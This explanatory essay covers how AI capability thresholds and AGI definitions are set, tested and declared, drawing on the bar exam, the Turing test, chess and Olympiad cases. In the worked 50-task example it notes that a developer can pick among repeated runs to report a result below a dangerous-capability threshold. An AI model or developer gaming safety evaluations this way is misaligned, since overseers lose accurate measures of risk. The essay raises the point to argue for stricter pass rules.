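# How AI capability thresholds are defined, and who declares them crossed

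## What is a capability threshold, and what makes a definition of one operational?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that counts as a milestone or triggers an obligation when an AI system reaches it. The best-known example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. AI companies also publish safety policies that name dangerous levels of ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and tie extra safeguards to them. Legislators write thresholds into laws, and forecasters bet on when systems will reach them.

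Capability thresholds mostly do not exist until somebody sets them, although people often talk as if a system visibly crossed one on a particular day. Ability comes in degrees, and a system can be strong at one task and weak at a closely related one. For two people to judge the same system independently and agree on whether it has reached a threshold, they need an operational definition, which specifies the test, the conditions and the result required for the term to apply.

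### Bridgman's ruler and Turing's game

The idea of an operational definition comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so extreme that every existing gauge broke down, and he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) links his philosophy to this problem. In 1927 Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which people measure it. His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light there and back, and the distance to a remote star by a long chain of inference. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, each method defines a different concept. Physicists may use one word for them only because the methods give the same numbers wherever their ranges overlap.

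Bridgman later conceded that his 1927 sentence went too far. Philosophers had objected that people mean more by "length" than any procedure for measuring it. Psychologists kept a milder version of the idea. Edward Tolman, for example, defined hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding, without claiming that hunger was nothing else. An operational definition in this weaker sense is a working convention that can be checked and revised.

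In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) similarly replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He refused to answer the question by studying how people use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Turing meant this as a forecast, but organisers of later contests used it as a pass mark.

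Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, argues that the imitation game is a criterion for thinking rather than the operational definition many writers call it. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would fail. On Copeland's reading, success is arguably enough to show thinking, while failure shows little. Many capability thresholds are asymmetric in the same way, and treating a failed test as proof of inability is a mistake Turing had already pointed out.

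### The parts of a usable threshold

A threshold that people can apply needs six parts: the ability it refers to, the tasks that sample that ability, a standard of comparison (either a fixed score or a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people), the test conditions, the pass rule, and a named judge. If any part is missing, two honest people can disagree about whether the same results cross the threshold. For example, people have argued about nearly every one of these parts in the claim that GPT-4 "passes the bar exam."

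OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The Uniform Bar Exam is a licensing test for lawyers that many US states share. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of about 297, above the pass mark of every jurisdiction that uses the exam. Arizona's pass mark, which is high, is 273, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. OpenAI advertised the result as being in the top 10% of test-takers.

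The ability named in a threshold can be read in more than one way. One person may take "passes the bar exam" to mean "answers exam questions well", and another may take it to mean "could do a lawyer's job". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives reasons to keep these apart. The exam covers general law rather than the doctrine of any one state, and lawyers do not spend their days on multiple-choice questions. It is therefore a poor test of whether a person or a machine could do a lawyer's job.

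The comparison group was the most disputed part of GPT-4's bar exam result. The 90th percentile figure appears to be based on score charts from February exams in Illinois, which many people take after failing in July. In February 2021, the state had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with different groups of test takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
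|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | – | – |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The two lower rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution, and Martínez gives both 45th and 48th for the last group in different places. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. Still, "top 10%" seems meaningless without a stated comparison group.

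Test conditions matter too. Human candidates sit the exam without books, but GPT-4 was trained on a huge body of text, so Martínez considers its exam effectively open-book. Katz's team maintained that the exam questions were not in the training data, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot verify this. The same paper adds that the team presented only GPT-4's best performances on the essays. The pass rule was incomplete because nobody had fixed in advance how many attempts count.

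Katz and his co-authors judged the written answers themselves, whereas a candidate for the bar does not choose the examiner. Katz told the Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* that they tried to mark fairly, and there is no reason to doubt it. But two of the four authors had ties to Casetext, a company that had just launched a legal assistant running on GPT-4, as LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported.

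The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is better supported than its reported percentile. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but doubted the reported written score of 140. The total was 298, so the written score could be 25 points lower and GPT-4 would still pass in Arizona. A fixed passing score is easier to defend than a percentile because it doesn't depend on how other test-takers did.

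Definitions of AGI leave the same gaps. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and asks which humans, which tasks, and with what access and effort. He also proposes asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies and checks the result, and who may revise it. He applied this scheme to definitions he had selected, and nobody else has tested it yet, but the questions are sensible.

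### Declaration, verification and trigger

A declaration is a statement by some party that a system has crossed a threshold. Verification is someone else's check of that statement. A trigger is the consequence in law, contract or policy that follows once the threshold counts as crossed.

For a human candidate, the bar exam combines declaration, verification and a trigger. Examiners with no stake in the result mark the papers, and a pass opens the way to a licence. For GPT-4, Katz's team and OpenAI declared the pass, and one researcher later made a partial check. There was no trigger, since no state was going to license a language model. A declaration can still affect what people do. Martínez worries that inflated figures lead lawyers, and people without lawyers, to rely on tools they would otherwise avoid.

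Any of the three can be missing. A developer may declare a threshold crossed without anyone checking, or an outside group may confirm a result that triggers no rule. A problem arises when a rule takes effect only if the party it would burden declares the threshold crossed, because that party can avoid the rule's requirements by staying quiet.

### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can declare a threshold crossed too early, before the system reaches it, or too late, some time after. No finite test removes both errors, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which one is worse.

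Suppose the judge thinks that the system has crossed the threshold with probability p. Call the cost of a premature declaration E and the cost of a late one L. Declaring now risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × E, and waiting risks p × L. Declaring is therefore the better choice when

p > E / (E + L).

In a prize competition, E is large because after a wrong award the sponsor cannot easily recover the money, and rival teams stop working towards a goal that nobody has reached. A late award mostly means that a deserving team has to retake the test. If a wrong award does nine times as much harm as a delayed one, the sponsor should pay only when at least 90% sure.

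A safety rule turns this around. Declaring late means that a dangerous system runs without safeguards, and some of the harm may be permanent. Declaring early means expense, delay and annoyed users. With the costs at nine to one in that direction, the developer should act at a probability of 10%, long before anyone has proof. (There is a limit to this. A rule that raises false alarms every month will lose the people who are supposed to follow it.)

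Contracts are different because one side's loss is the other's gain. If declaring a threshold crossed ends a partner's rights, an early declaration harms the partner and a late one harms the other side. Neither is obviously the more cautious choice, so the parties will fight over who judges and who may appeal.

### A worked example: 50 tasks and a pass mark of 80%

Even a complete definition leaves room for luck. Take a system whose true success rate is 78%, meaning that it would solve 78% of all the tasks that the test could have drawn. It sits a test of 50 tasks with a pass mark of 80%, so it needs at least 40 right. By the definition it should fail. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that it passes anyway is the sum, for k from 40 to 50, of

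C(50, k) × 0.78^k × 0.22^(50 − k),

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks the system solves. The sum is 0.4448. The system has about a 44% chance of passing a test that it ought to fail.

Suppose the developer runs the test three times, with fresh tasks each time, and reports the best result. The system fails all three times with probability 0.5552³, or about 0.171, so it passes at least once about 83% of the time, even though the developer has neither lied nor improved the system.

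Other pass rules give other chances, and a second system with a true rate of 82%, which deserves to pass, shows the opposite error.

| Pass rule | True rate 78% passes | True rate 82% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50, one sitting | 44% | 72% |
| 40 of 50, best of three | 83% | 98% |
| 120 of 150, three sittings pooled | 32% | 77% |
| 45 of 50, one sitting | 2% | 9% |
| 400 of 500, one sitting | 15% | 89% |

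Raising the pass mark to 45 would stop the undeserving system from passing almost entirely, but it would do the same to the deserving one. Only adding tasks reduces both false passes and false failures. Pooling the results of three sittings requires the same amount of testing from the developer as picking the best of three, but lowers the false pass rate from 83% to 32%.

When the ability is dangerous, the developer would rather score low. If the developer of the 82% system can run the test three times and choose which result to report, it can show a result below the pass mark 63% of the time. A pass rule that doesn't cover repeat attempts therefore favours whoever runs the test, whether they want a high score or a low one.

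Few test-makers account for chance when comparing results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for these comparisons.

### The test and the ability behind it

The 78% in that example was a success rate on tasks of the kind in the test. Whether those tasks represent the ability people care about is a separate question. Psychologists call it construct validity, which means how far a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. On Bridgman's strictest view, the question makes no sense because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a test that defines a concept is automatically valid. That view is suitable for a bet, where both sides agreed to the rules and want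 to know who won, but not for a safety rule, which exists because of what a system might do outside the test.

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a hypothetical machine that could win Turing's game without thinking, by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation of a given length. Copeland rightly answers that no real machine could store or search such a table, but simpler shortcuts are common. A model may reproduce the answer to a "reasoning" question from its training text. A model may also lose points because it put a correct answer in the wrong format.

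Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

Scores give some evidence about validity. Two tests of the same ability should rank models more similarly than tests of different abilities do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with technical problems, and compared the rankings. Tests labelled "reasoning" agreed with tests labelled "knowledge" about as well as with one another. Scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the named ability did (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138). One popular test of social bias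 agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Some of its questions ask which of two people is strong when the text gives no clue, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reading.

This means that a threshold phrased as "expert-level reasoning" and tested on one benchmark implies more precision than anyone can achieve. Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate in a machine because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, a single general ability may raise scores everywhere and hide real differences.

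A valid test can also become less informative once people treat its score as a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. In AI, the most obvious cause is contamination, where test questions or close variants of them end up in the training data. Bean and colleagues describe a slower cause that requires neither leaked questions nor bad faith. Researchers try many techniques, keep those that raise the score on a popular benchmark, and drop the rest. After some years, the remaining techniques suit that benchmark in particular, and scores rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of its subject, but models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind written by other researchers.

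They advise keeping some questions private. This slows the decay, but outsiders cannot inspect those questions, so they have to trust whoever holds them.

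## How were earlier AI milestones declared reached?

Whether people continue to accept that an AI milestone was reached depends largely on who wrote the rule for reaching it, when they wrote it, and who judged the result. Hardly anyone now disputes that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the 2014 announcement that a chatbot had passed the Turing test was discredited within days.

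### Chess and the Fredkin Prize

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a prize for computer chess at Carnegie Mellon University. It offered $5,000 for the first program to play at master level, $10,000 for roughly grandmaster level, and $100,000 for the first program to beat the reigning world champion in a match. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, took the first award in the early 1980s. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, took the second in 1989. The university was giving its own prize to its own students, but this conflict of interest hardly mattered because the machine had earned its rating in tournament games against outsiders.

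Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 but lost easily to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, a year later. Its main designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in Philadelphia in 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. That summer, the administrators of the Fredkin Prize paid out the $100,000 under a rule set 17 years earlier.

Kasparov disputed the conditions of the match. After losing the second game, he asked for Deep Blue's logs and hinted that a strong human player had helped it. IBM refused, but published the logs later. The agreed rules let IBM's engineers adjust the program between games. Deep Blue's team could also study games from Kasparov's whole career, while he had not seen the machine's practice games. After the match, IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine. Twenty years later, in his book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov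 concluded that Deep Blue's team had not cheated. His complaint about unequal preparation still seems fair, but he had accepted the terms, and the complaint doesn't change the result.

However, a six-game match is weak evidence of which player is stronger. Suppose two players are equal and draw half their games (three of the six games in 1997 were draws). Each game then works like two coin tosses worth half a point each. The chance of a 3–3 tie is C(12, 6) / 2^12, or about 23%, which leaves each player with a 39% chance of winning the match. Even a player who would score only 45% of the points in the long run has about a 26% chance of winning it.

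Fredkin's rule avoided this difficulty because it rewarded a public event. The claim that computers play better chess than any human is about ability, and the evidence for it came later. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 between leading players and programs on commercially available computers ended in draws. Programs won decisively in 2005, and again in 2006 against Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion. Nobody has staged a major match since, and a program on a phone can now beat the strongest players. The prize committee was right that its condition had been met in May 1997, but anyone who announced then that computers had overtaken people at chess was perhaps a few years early.

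### The Turing test before language models

Turing forecast that by about 2000, interrogators would make the correct identification at most 70% of the time, so a computer with a memory of 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would fool them at least 30% of the time. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance. By his estimates, machines would reach the 30% mark about half a century before they stood a chance in an unrestricted game.

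From 1991, the American businessman Hugh Loebner funded a regular contest for humanlike computer programs. Nobody ever won its grand prize of $100,000, but each year the judges gave a smaller award to the most humanlike program, so the contest always had a winner, however poor the entries were. At the first contest, judges three times mistook Cynthia Clay, a human expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought so little of the event that he offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop it. The last contest was in 2019, but a forecasting question about general AI still uses its silver award as a condition.

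The best-known declaration came from the University of Reading, which ran a contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Judges held five-minute typed conversations, and a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, fooled 10 of the 30 judges. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, because the chatbot had fooled 33% of the judges and the university treated 30% as the threshold.

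Critics objected at once that the university had turned a forecast into a pass mark. They also objected to the character. A boy writing in his second language has a ready excuse for odd grammar, missing knowledge and changes of subject, so the judges had little to probe. (The press release even called the program a supercomputer.)

Goostman also passed by only one judge, since fooling nine would have made exactly 30%, which was not enough. A chatbot that fools 25% of judges in the long run will fool at least 10 out of 30 about 20% of the time. Researchers at Reading had also run similar events before. A program called Elbot fooled 3 of 12 judges in 2008, and Goostman itself reached 29% in 2012. With enough contests, some program was likely to pass by luck, just as a developer who reports the best of three sittings is likely to get a pass. The institution that chose the rule also ran the contest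 and announced the result, and almost no specialists accepted it.

### A better experiment and no agreed verdict

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a far more careful test at the University of California, San Diego. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, to repeat the study, 158 paid online workers. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

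Some of the language models received only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture and video games, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't try very hard to seem human. A model won if the interrogator picked it over the real person as the human.

| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Online workers |
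|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators could not reliably tell it from a person, meaning its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Both models with personas met that standard in both groups. Under the 30% mark used in 2014, both models without personas would also have passed across all games. ELIZA came within three points of the 30% mark among the online workers, which I think is a good reason to discard that mark.

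Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's result does not have this weakness, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than the real person. They could still spot ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing.

Jones and Bergen declared the Turing test passed, but no wider agreement followed, partly because nobody had the authority to settle the question. Turing named no judge, and he did not specify whether interrogators should be experts or what they should have at stake. A sceptic can therefore accept every number in the table and still ask for an hour-long test with a trained examiner. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and payment for correct answers as further work.

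The persona raises another difficulty, since people wrote it and the models did not robustly pass without it. Jones and Bergen call this a distinction without a difference, because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. That argument works for the question of whether an AI system can pass, but less well for a threshold that names a particular model, which has to specify who may write the instructions. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, but they then tested it on new games under registered hypotheses, which is much better than reporting the best of several attempts.

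Many people also doubt that the result shows much about intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures humanlikeness and is not a direct measure of intelligence. Their narrower finding, that people in five-minute chats could not pick out the human, is well supported.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

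The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. They must write full proofs, which the organisers' coordinators mark. The contest had a scoring system and experienced judges long before AI companies took an interest in it, but its rules did not cover machines.

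Google DeepMind claimed a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 28 points. Its systems worked in specialist formal languages and took two to three days, far longer than students get. In 2025, its Gemini model solved five problems in ordinary language within the time limit and scored 35, exactly the cutoff for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators had graded and certified the answers using the same criteria as for students. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points in a statement that Google released and Dawn (2025) reported.

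OpenAI claimed the same score that year but used its own graders. According to an AFP report in the Himalaya Times (2025), the company said three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, described two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. OpenAI also published before Google did. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as writing that the IMO Board had asked laboratories to wait until the results were independently verified and the students had received recognition. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his company had spoken to a board member before announcing.

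The IMO coordinators could confirm that Google's proofs earned 35 points, but not that the model had worked under conditions like a student's. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports Dolinar's warning that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power used and any human involvement. The same article describes a common technique in which a model writes many solutions, grades them itself and submits the best, which a student has no equivalent way of doing.

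In July 2026, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, entered its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei entered its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* cites Xiaohongshu itself for the statement that IMO organisers graded dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, also reports the score without quoting an organiser.

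It is less clear whether the organisers graded Huawei's system. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who say that they graded both Chinese systems. But *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes dots-note-3.0 as the first model to get full marks from official graders and credits no other. The investor Deedy Das also reported 42 points for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to Jurnalul, AI agents marked those answers.

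| Claim | Points | Who graded | Public confirmation by the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | IMO coordinators | Yes, of the score but not the method |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI | No |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, by the company's account | None known |
| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, by Jurnalul's account | None known |
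| Four models tested by Das, 2026 | 42 | AI agents, by Jurnalul's account | No |

The lack of confirmation is not evidence that the 2026 scores are wrong. Unlike most test answers, a proof can be checked by any competent reader without trusting whoever produced it, and Xiaohongshu has published at least one of its six. The test conditions are harder to check. 机器之心 reports that dots-note-3.0 drafted several candidate proofs, then repeatedly looked for gaps and revised them, with help from the programming language Python. Students have no computer, and OpenAI had deliberately used no tools the year before. "Gold-medal level" therefore described results achieved under different conditions in the two years.

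### The AI effect

After each of these results, sceptics replied that the task had never required real intelligence. AI researchers call this pattern the AI effect, though the more common accusation is that sceptics move the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, complained in *Machines Who Think* (2004) that once a machine solves a problem, people stop counting the problem as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

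The sceptics answer that the task was a poor proxy from the start, and that people only noticed when a machine found another way to do it. One way to test this is to read what people wrote before the machine succeeded.

The complaint about moving goalposts has a real basis in chess. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with the game. By 1996 he had changed his mind and said that chess apparently didn't require thought. But he had good reason to change his view, because Deep Blue could only play chess and his earlier guess was wrong.

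The charge that critics invent objections to deny a machine's success is weaker for the Turing test, because the objections are much older than GPT-4.5's result. Jones and Bergen cite a 1964 paper in which Keith Gunderson worried about gullible judges, and the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass without any intelligence.

Their experiment also gives some evidence that ordinary people's standards have shifted. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. In 2025, few interrogators tried such questions, and a witness's ignorance of something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social skill as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate, since computers have long been good at logic and numbers.

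The Olympiad falls between the two. Scientific American notes that contest problems are unlike the questions professional mathematicians work on, and mathematicians were telling students much the same before any AI did well. Still, OpenAI presented its 2025 result as meeting a long-standing grand challenge for the field. It would be fair to accuse a sceptic of changing standards if they had accepted the Olympiad as a grand challenge in 2024 and rejected it in 2026, but not if they had always said that research was the real test.

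Nobody in these disputes retracted the result. People who thought less of chess as a test of intelligence after 1997 still agreed that Kasparov had lost. They changed their minds about what Deep Blue's win implied, which no match rule could have settled.

### What the settled cases share

The verdicts that held up were about narrow claims, either the result of one match or the marks on six proofs. Each standard was written before the successful attempt, by people with no particular machine to favour. Fredkin's rule was older than Deep Blue, and the IMO's marking system was older than language models. The judges had little discretion, and outsiders could check their decisions by replaying the games or reading the proofs.

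Setting a threshold in advance is not enough to establish that a milestone has been reached. Reading announced its 30% mark before Goostman reached it, but the mark measured nothing that specialists cared about. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses and released their transcripts, and their narrow result stands, but "passing the Turing test" is still too loosely defined for anyone to settle whether it has happened.

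Rules written for people also leave gaps when machines take part. The IMO, for example, never needed a rule limiting how many drafts a contestant could write in parallel. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023, closed one of these gaps in advance. It reserved its main award for a publicly shared model, so the closed systems of 2025 were ineligible regardless of score.

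A wide margin can make up for some flaws in a rule. Deep Blue won by a single point in disputed conditions, and the dispute faded as ordinary programs went on to beat champions on ordinary hardware. AI results in the Olympiad have also become more decisive. Google's 35 points in 2025 only just reached the gold cutoff. The 2026 cutoff was 29, according to Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026), so a score of 42 clears it by 13. A system with that score could lose a whole problem to a stricter limit on time or computing power and still have enough points for gold.

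## What do the main definitions of AGI measure, and where does each draw the line?

Current definitions of AGI measure at least five things: how much paid work a system could do, how it ranks against skilled adults, how it scores on tests of human mental abilities, how efficiently it learns, and how well it would pursue goals in any environment. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, so people who agree on everything it does can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

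Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could fill almost any industrial or military role that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and has helped write three of the definitions below. Those three differ a good deal, which suggests that people choose a definition to suit a purpose.

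### The share of paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the same document, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

The threshold is "most" work, and where that falls depends on how work is counted. A system that can do every job held by 60% of workers passes by headcount, but not by pay if those jobs bring in only 40% of all wages. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which an AI agent passes if it does a job and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

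Weighting by pay has its own problem, because the weights change as AI improves. Once machines do a task cheaply, its price falls and it makes up less of the economy, while work that only people can do makes up more. A system could keep taking over tasks and never reach half of what employers pay for at the time. Some forecasters address this by fixing the list of jobs. Aguilera Briones describes a common threshold of automating more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

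The charter's definition does not mention cost either. A system that drafts a better contract than a lawyer, but uses $5,000 of computing power to do it, outperforms the lawyer and would still get no clients. (Surveys of AI researchers often close this gap by asking about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.)

The largest ambiguity in OpenAI's definition is whether it includes physical work. Nursing, plumbing and building are all economically valuable, so on a plain reading they count, and the date of AGI then depends on progress in robotics. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is a reasonable guess, but anyone outside OpenAI who applies the definition has to rely on its wording.

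Critics also object that economic value is not a mental ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. This example counts against the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, but it has little force against the charter, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most jobs. Morris and colleagues object that economic value appears only after deployment, so the law or public distaste could prevent a capable system from qualifying. This objection also depends on how the definition is read, because a system can outperform people in a trial without ever being deployed.

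Defenders of the economic definition reply that people care about AGI largely because of how it would affect work. Measuring work directly is therefore reasonable for anyone planning for mass unemployment. It is a poor way to find out whether a machine can think as broadly as a person, because much of what people do well is unpaid.

OpenAI has worded its definition of AGI in different ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which was on OpenAI's website in April 2024, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. That July, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's five-step ladder for ranking AI progress, which included a step for AI that does the work of an organisation. In April 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published new principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that they put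 less weight on AGI than the charter had. OpenAI's *Our principles* commits the company to being transparent about changes to its operating principles, but not to consulting anyone else before making them.

### Rank against skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and kept what they thought worked. They argue that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, and should cover both the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. The definition should require mental tasks, including learning new skills, and treat physical ones as a bonus. A system should qualify by demonstrating the ability, even if it hasn't been deployed. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life. They prefer a series of levels to a single threshold.

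*Position: Levels of AGI* grades each system on two axes and gives example systems for each grade. Performance is how well the system does compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
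| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models as Emerging overall, which is Level 1.

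The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing with that of fluent, literate people, and by the same rule its programming with that of programmers. This makes "Competent AGI" much harder to reach than its name suggests. Most people have never learned most skills, so if the task list includes specialist work, nobody is at the 50th percentile on most of the tasks. Morris and colleagues consider Level 2 the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI but match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Level 4, so two companies could both announce AGI and mean systems two levels apart.

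The second axis is the framework's most useful feature because it explains why Stockfish, which plays chess better than any human, does not count as progress towards AGI in the way that a mediocre chatbot does. But the axis has only two positions, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for systems that combine general ability with special strength in some field, such as medical language models. Both changes make sense, since "a wide range" of tasks could mean thirty or three thousand.

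The framework's more serious gap is that it has no test for assigning levels. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate and accept that unambiguous ones need a standard benchmark. Until someone builds that benchmark, a developer and a critic can place the same model on different levels without contradicting the framework.

Morris and colleagues present the levels as a common language for comparing models. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects on political grounds that this kind of language only appears neutral. Morris and colleagues partly answer this by openly asking for tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons, but they don't specify which people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes making AGI a research goal at all, and therefore rejects drawing any line.

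### Scores on ten mental abilities

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors tried to supply an actual test. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models who had earlier proposed his own definition with five sample tasks.

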